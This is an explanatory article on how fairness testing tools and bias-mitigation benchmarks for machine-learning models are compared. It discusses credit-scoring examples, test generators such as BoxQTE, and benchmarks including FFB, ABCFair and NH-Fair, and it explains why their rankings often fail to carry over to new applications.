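A generator can find a huge number of discriminatory instances in a model that almost never discriminates. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) presents BoxQTE, a program for models made of many decision trees. Such a model divides the possible inputs into boxes and gives every input in a box the same prediction. BoxQTE compares pairs of boxes to calculate upper and lower bounds on the share of all inputs that are fair.

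One credit model tested for age discrimination was fair on 99.96% of its input space, yet BoxQTE produced 999,987 discriminatory instances in 32 seconds. Competing generators found at most 1,930 in an hour. These counts differ widely for the same model, so they don't measure how common discrimination is. A mostly fair model can have this many discriminatory instances because input spaces are so large. Du and Chen's version of German Credit has 8.85 billion possible inputs, and 0.04% of them would be about 3.5 million.

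The share of discriminatory instances can mislead in the same way. In the CausalFT experiments, 19% to 32% of the inputs that the six unaided generators produced for one German Credit network were discriminatory by sex, as the faulty codes define it. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measured a rate of 2.6% for a German Credit network before repair. The networks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a directed search should produce a much higher share than ordinary sampling.

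Discrimination can also exist where sampling finds none. In each of 100 rounds, Huang and colleagues drew 100 random records from a bank-marketing dataset and changed each person's age. For four of the networks, no decision changed, yet both PyCT and Fairify found discriminatory pairs in all four. This suggests that few customers resembling the people in the dataset would encounter these faults.

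Whether a fault affects customers depends on how realistic the inputs are. Monjezi and colleagues measured realism by training a simple classifier to tell real records from generated ones, with higher scores for data that was harder to tell apart. On the Adult dataset, inputs drawn at random from each column's permitted values scored 0.01, while two generative models scored 0.74 and 0.78. On German Credit, random inputs scored 0.05 and the generative models scored 0.39 and 0.54. Xiao and colleagues argue for natural instances because they are more likely to appear in the population. However, many natural instances may be minor variations on one unusual applicant, so the number of instances can overstate the number of people they represent.

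A tester can estimate what share of applicants a fault affects by running the flip script from the previous section on a random sample of recent applications. If 3 of 2,000 decisions change, the estimated rate is 0.15%. A test generator can then help identify what those three applicants have in common.

### Developers testing their own tools

Most of these results come from people who built one of the tools in the comparison, which often gives the new tool an advantage even if the results are correct. Monjezi and colleagues, for example, also present a mitigation method that spends an hour per task searching for model settings that reduce their extreme-value measure. It improved that measure in 18 of 20 cases, while a competing method did so in 10. This shows that their search works, but the competing method aims to reduce something else, the largest error in any group.

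Adapting a baseline to a new type of model can also weaken it. ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair use the internals of neural networks, so Du and Chen modified them for logistic regressions and random forests. In 324 of the 1,296 CausalFT cases, the baseline is therefore a modified version that the original developers never tuned. BoxQTE has a different advantage because it uses the structure of the trees, while a generator such as Aequitas uses only the model's decisions.

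A baseline's score can also vary greatly between studies. Akash and colleagues report that their program HyFair found an average of 18.6 discriminatory instances on AC2, a network trained on the Adult dataset, compared with 0.6 for Fairify, which often found none. Huang and colleagues list AC2 among the models where Fairify succeeded, but they varied only race, while HyFair's test covered 90 combinations of protected attributes.

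### Conditions for a fair comparison

Every generator in a comparison should test the same trained models, with identical weights. Some of these models should be poorly tuned and some should be trained on biased data, since either condition can change how the generators rank. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) calls it an open problem whether the usual datasets and networks are representative enough for fairness testing. A company choosing a generator should therefore include its own model in the comparison.

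The programs also need the same protected attributes, permitted values and definition of discrimination. Akash and colleagues report that HyFair certified two of the bank-marketing networks, BM4 and BM7, as fair, but PyCT and Fairify both found discriminatory pairs in each. One possible reason is that HyFair ignores differences in output below a chosen tolerance, while the tests with PyCT and Fairify counted any change in the decision. Until someone runs all three programs with the same definition, nobody can tell whether one of them is wrong.

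All generators should start from the same seeds. If a generator's method includes choosing seeds, researchers should run it with both its own seeds and the shared ones. They should run every generator on the same hardware, with the same limits on running time and queries to the model, and count preparation such as training LIMI's generative network towards those limits. They should record the number of instances found throughout the run, not only the total, because a generator that leads after a minute may be behind after an hour. They should also rank generators that need gradients separately from those that need only the model's decisions, since a tester without access to the model's internals can't use gradient-based generators.

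Researchers should choose the main measure and decide how to count profiles before the first run. Counting only distinct profiles of possible people keeps a generator from getting credit for 74 versions of the same applicant that differ only in age. The comparison should include random sampling to show how much directed search adds. Researchers should run each generator several times, and someone with no stake in the result should give all the generators the same amount of tuning.

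## Benchmarks that rank bias-mitigation methods

Comparisons of mitigation methods need the same controls as comparisons of test generators, but each method also gets at least two scores, one for fairness and one for accuracy. A lender could eliminate the gap in approval rates between groups by approving everyone, or avoid losing accuracy by leaving its model unchanged, so neither score is enough on its own. Researchers can't rank the methods until they decide how much accuracy they would give up for a smaller gap.

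### From two scores to one ranking

Researchers benchmark bias-mitigation methods by running them all with the same datasets, protected attributes, model types, metrics, random splits into training and test data, and tuning budget, which is the number of settings they try for each method. Many methods have a setting that controls how strongly they correct for unfairness, so one method can produce a series of models with different balances of accuracy and fairness.

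If one method is fairer and more accurate than another at every mitigation strength, it ranks higher under any sensible rule. That seldom happens, so researchers need a rule for the remaining cases. They can cap the fairness gap and rank the methods that meet the cap by accuracy, or limit the loss of accuracy and rank by the gap. They can also rank the methods on each dataset and average the ranks, or count how often one method is significantly better than another. With average ranks and counts of wins, a trivial improvement can count as much as a large one.

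### The early benchmarks

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues made one of the first broad comparisons of bias-mitigation methods in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (2018). They found that many fairness measures correlate strongly, although different methods tend to suit particular measures. They also found that the methods were sensitive to how the data was split into training and test sets. *FairPrep* (2019) used some of the same datasets, classifiers and methods, and showed that evaluation practice and data cleaning can also change how well a method works.

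Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, tried to remove such differences by preparing every dataset by the same rules. They found that accuracies on the Adult dataset differed by up to 0.17 across five earlier papers. On German Credit, reported accuracies ranged from 0.69 to 0.78, while approving everyone would score 0.70. Their Fair Fairness Benchmark covers only in-processing methods, which act during training. It comprises 45,079 training runs on 14 datasets of tables and images, with a further test on text.

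Han and colleagues first trained ordinary models to see which datasets had a stable gap to correct. They don't recommend German Credit, where the gaps varied so much between runs that a method could appear to halve one by luck. Over ten runs, the gap in selection rates between the groups supposed to be men and women averaged 7.4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. The equalized odds gap averaged 14.5 points, with a standard deviation of 11.6.

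They then divided each method's scores by those of the ordinary model and plotted accuracy against fairness. HSIC, which penalizes statistical dependence between the predictions and the protected attribute, gave the best overall balance but did less well on images. Few earlier papers had used it for comparison. Adversarial debiasing gave erratic results. It trains a second model to guess the protected attribute from the first model's predictions, and penalizes the first model when the guesses succeed.

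*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) argues that searching for the best method on each dataset has little practical value because users need different things. Its benchmark covers ten methods and lets the user choose the fairness definition, how people are grouped, and whether the model outputs scores or yes-or-no decisions. It measures unfairness as the largest relative distance between any group's rate and the overall rate. In the first loan example, the bank approves 48% of all applicants, 60% of orange ones and 30% of blue ones. The distances are 0.60/0.48 − 1 = 0.25 and 1 − 0.30/0.48 = 0.375, so the violation is 0.375. The benchmark reports each method's best performance with a violation below a chosen cap.

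On a large census dataset about public health insurance, Defrance and colleagues found that the order of two methods reversed depending on whether the model produced scores or yes-or-no decisions. For scores, they measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With sex, age and race considered separately, a Fairret method that penalizes unfairness during training had an AUROC of 81.2%, the same as the unmitigated model. Error Parity, which sets a separate cut-off for each group, reached only 68.0%. For yes-or-no decisions with unfairness capped at 0.30, Error Parity had an accuracy of 78.3%, half a percentage point below the unmitigated model, while the Fairret method never met the cap.

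### When the labels are the problem

The usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy depends on the recorded outcomes being right. If past decisions understated one group's ability, a fairer model's predictions will differ from the records more often, and its measured accuracy will fall because it corrected the error.

Defrance and colleagues tested bias-mitigation methods on data about 856 school pupils, labelled with both people's guesses about each pupil's results and the actual results. They trained models on the guesses. As the models became fairer, they lost accuracy when judged against the guesses but gained it when fairness and accuracy were both judged against the actual results. The methods with the better trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual results. The dataset is small, and guesses about pupils may be biased in a different way from a bank's records, but the experiment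 shows that a ranking can favour the methods that best preserve the bias in the labels.

### Two methods that swap places

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied eight established mitigation methods to several tasks, including income prediction on Adult with sex as the protected attribute. The table gives the results for four of the methods, averaged over four model types and three random splits. The gaps are absolute values.

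| Method | Accuracy | Statistical parity difference | Equal opportunity difference | Average odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.849 | 0.181 | 0.096 | 0.086 |
| Correlation tuning | 0.845 | 0.133 | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.841 | 0.048 | 0.218 | 0.117 |
| Equalized odds processing | 0.826 | 0.105 | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| Reject option classification | 0.776 | 0.036 | 0.157 | 0.118 |

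Correlation tuning adjusts correlations in the training data. Equalized odds processing and reject option classification change the trained model's decisions, but reject option classification does so only for people near the cut-off.

Adversarial debiasing ranks well above correlation tuning on statistical parity but well below it on equal opportunity, where it more than doubles the original gap in true positive rates. This is probably because a smaller share of women than men in the Adult dataset earn over $50,000, so a model that selects both sexes at similar rates may have to give women the higher true positive rate. The metrics are reported as absolute values, so they would not show that the gap had changed direction.

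The ranking also depends on how much accuracy loss is accepted. On statistical parity, reject option classification ranks first if there is no limit, but it lowers accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. Adversarial debiasing ranks first if the limit is one point, and MAAT ranks first if it is 0.6 points. MAAT, which is not in the table, combines a model trained for accuracy with one trained for fairness. On average odds, equalized odds processing ranks first with no limit, and correlation tuning ranks first with a limit of one point.

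### Perfect fairness from useless data

A benchmark that measures fairness but not prediction quality can rank a useless method first. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) presents a newer benchmark, also called FairPrep, which covers four pre-processing methods on five datasets. It first measures the altered data, then trains a model on that data and tests it at 99 cut-offs.

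Learned Fair Representations, which re-encodes each record to hide the protected attribute, got a perfect disparate impact ratio of 1 on German Credit in the data stage because it labelled all 1,000 borrowers as good risks. Oldfield and colleagues rightly warn that such data may be unusable.

Some results at the data stage also follow directly from how the methods work. In the first loan example, reweighing gives orange applicants who repay a weight of 0.9 and orange defaulters 1.2, while the corresponding blue weights are 1.2 and 0.8. The weighted base rate is then 0.60 for both groups, so the gap disappears by construction. Disparate Impact Remover changes the features but not the labels, so it can't affect a base rate. Oldfield and colleagues conclude from its unchanged scores that the method is insufficient, but only a trained model could show that. They report model results only for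 reweighing on Adult, where the gaps mostly shrank and accuracy stayed about the same.

### Language models against established methods

Li and colleagues compared large language models with the eight established methods. Each language-model method turns a person's record into a sentence and prompts the model for a prediction, with 16 solved examples in the prompt. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the examples. One chooses them so that half come from the unprivileged group and half have the favourable label.

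The study covered six tasks from Adult, COMPAS and a dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers (not German Credit), with GPT-4o-mini as the main language model. On average, the established methods' statistical parity difference was 48% smaller and their equal opportunity difference was 60% smaller. They were significantly better in 13 of 18 fairness comparisons and 20 of 24 accuracy comparisons. The overall result on Adult was the same with four stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, though developers have released stronger models since.

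These comparisons pool eight methods on each side, but a user needs only one. On COMPAS with sex as the protected attribute, the prompt with balanced examples had a statistical parity difference of 0.015. The best established method on that measure, equalized odds processing, had a difference of 0.040 and was less accurate (0.609 against 0.640). The averages support starting with established methods, but a language model may still be the better choice for a particular task.

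Earlier papers had reported better results for language models, and Li and colleagues trace much of the difference to the test data. Those papers tested on samples with equal numbers from each group and equal numbers of each outcome. A perfect model has a statistical parity difference of zero on such a sample, even if the real base rates are unequal. On Adult with sex as the protected attribute, the average statistical parity difference was 0.074 on balanced samples and 0.162 on natural ones. The equal opportunity difference was nearly the same on both (0.093 and 0.089), as expected for a gap in true positive rates.

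Fine-tuning, which adjusts the language model itself on the full training data, worked better than prompting. It had smaller average gaps than the established methods in 61% of comparisons, but none of these differences was significant. It cost about $8 and took about an hour for each task and method.

### Who gains and who loses

The gap between groups can shrink because the unprivileged group gained or because the privileged group lost, and its size alone doesn't show which happened. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen and colleagues distinguished these cases for their 256 combinations of method and task.

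| Change in selection rate | Privileged group | Unprivileged group |
|---|---|---|
| Significant rise | 19 of 256 cases | 164 of 256 cases |
| No significant change | 104 | 84 |
| Significant fall | 133 | 8 |

Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum pattern, but the term is loose because the gains and losses differed in size. Adversarial debiasing lowered the privileged group's average selection rate by 0.026 and raised the unprivileged group's by only 0.006, while equalized odds processing lowered the privileged group's rate by 0.024 and raised the unprivileged group's by 0.044. False positive rates also rose for the unprivileged group in 156 cases. In lending, that means more loans to people who will default, which harms the bank and may harm the borrower.

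MirrorFair trains one model on the real data and another on copies with the protected attribute flipped, then combines their predictions. Chen and colleagues also tried a one-sided version that uses the combined predictions only for the unprivileged group, to avoid making the privileged group worse off. Compared with ordinary MirrorFair, the one-sided version gave the privileged group a higher true positive rate in 16 of 32 tasks and a lower one in 1. Accuracy did not change significantly in 28 tasks. Statistical parity difference was worse in 16 tasks and better in 1. A benchmark that ranks methods by statistical parity difference would therefore rank the ordinary version higher, although the one-sided version treats the unprivileged group about equally well.

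The one-sided version approves about ten more people per thousand than ordinary MirrorFair. A bank with a fixed number of loans can't approve those extra people, so it can approve more from one group only by approving fewer from the other. Like separate cut-offs, the one-sided version could also fail a flip test.

### Images and the no-harm rule

Earlier studies of images and text found a worse pattern, in which mitigation lowered performance for every group. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) presents NH-Fair, a benchmark built around avoiding this harm. It compares 13 methods on seven image datasets and also includes models that handle both images and language.

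Tan and colleagues train ordinary models with many settings and record the best accuracy that any of them reaches for each group. The model closest to both values becomes the baseline. For each mitigation method, they then choose the model with the smallest gap between the groups from those that are more accurate than the baseline for both. If there are none, they choose a model that is more accurate for the disadvantaged group but less accurate for the other. They accept a model that is less accurate for both groups only as a last resort.

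Many of the methods did not reliably beat the tuned baseline. The most consistent method was RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images and has no fairness goal. Tan and colleagues credit it with consistent parity gains, but in their results the accuracy gap between groups widened on five of the seven datasets. On FairFace, a collection of face photographs, the gap grew from 0.87 to 1.44 percentage points. RandAugment raised the accuracy of the worse-off group on six datasets and left it unchanged on the seventh. It therefore does well under the no-harm rule, but would mostly count as a failure if methods were ranked by the gap.

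Tan and colleagues tested image-and-language models without further training and found that they were not consistently fairer than a tuned baseline. When asked whether people in celebrity photographs had wavy hair, Llama 4 Scout was 83.7% accurate, with a gap of 7.6 points between men and women. The baseline was 86.6% accurate, with a gap of 6.8 points. On a simpler task, recognizing gender in face photographs, Gemma 3 was more accurate than the baseline and had a smaller gap between racial groups. Larger models were not reliably fairer either. The average gap for Qwen2.5-VL was 2.9 points with 7 billion parameters, 7.7 with 32 billion and 3.4 with 72 billion.

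### Unequal tuning and weak baselines

Tan and colleagues criticize FFB for tuning too little and omitting recent methods, and ABCFair for using fixed settings and only tabular data. They found that the choice of optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights) and its learning rate affected both accuracy and fairness, and that the best choice differed between datasets. Fixed settings therefore favour whichever methods they suit. NH-Fair searches for settings separately for each method and dataset. The searches took more than 10,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

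More tuning also gives a method more chances to score well by luck. Suppose two methods are equally good, and chance alone makes each setting's validation score vary with a standard deviation of one point. If one method is tried with 50 settings and the other with 5, the best score will be about 2.2 points above average for the first and 1.2 for the second. A separate test set removes this advantage. In NH-Fair, the post-processing method DFR seemed to help both groups on all seven datasets when measured on validation data, but on only two when measured on test data.

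A weak baseline can make almost any method look good. In Li and colleagues' results for COMPAS with race as the protected attribute, searching for better prompt examples cut the equal opportunity difference by 76%, from 0.778 with no examples in the prompt to 0.185. But ordinary classifiers without mitigation averaged 0.236, and all eight established mitigation methods scored below 0.185.

The Fairea benchmark introduced a useful minimum standard for mitigation methods, which is to do better than random changes to a model's decisions. The bank in the first loan example is right about 64 of its 100 applicants, with a statistical parity difference of −0.30. If it approved a random half of the applicants without reviewing them and kept its decisions for the rest, the expected difference would shrink to −0.15. Expected accuracy would fall only to 62%, because 60% of applicants would repay. A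 mitigation method that halves the difference and lowers accuracy by two points therefore does no better than this random change.

### Whether a ranking carries over

Standard benchmarks make claims easier to check. Without shared data preparation and splits, nobody can tell whether a new method is better or just had an easier test. FFB drew attention to a method that researchers had overlooked, and Li and colleagues' common set-up revealed the effect of balanced test samples. Companies that can't test dozens of methods can also use published rankings to rule out those that performed badly almost everywhere.

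The order of the remaining methods is much less likely to hold for a new application. Li and colleagues compared eight methods on Adult and COMPAS with sex as the protected attribute. Adversarial debiasing had the second-smallest statistical parity difference on Adult but the largest on COMPAS, where it widened the original gap from 0.284 to 0.348. The model types and metric were the same, and only the data differed. In the FairGround experiments, too, no method was consistently best.

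Adding more studies may not solve this, because many of them reuse the same data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that even comparative studies return to the usual benchmarks. Its eight evaluations of one post-processing method add data on agricultural loans, law students and online lending.

A bank can use the rankings to make a shortlist and then run its own comparison. It should first remove methods it can't use, such as those that need an applicant's protected attribute when it makes a decision. It should then tune its ordinary model as carefully as the alternatives and state in its test plan the largest loss of accuracy it will accept. Finally, it should test three or four methods, the tuned model and random approval on the same splits of its own records. The results will be a better guide to how the methods perform for its applicants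 than a published ranking.
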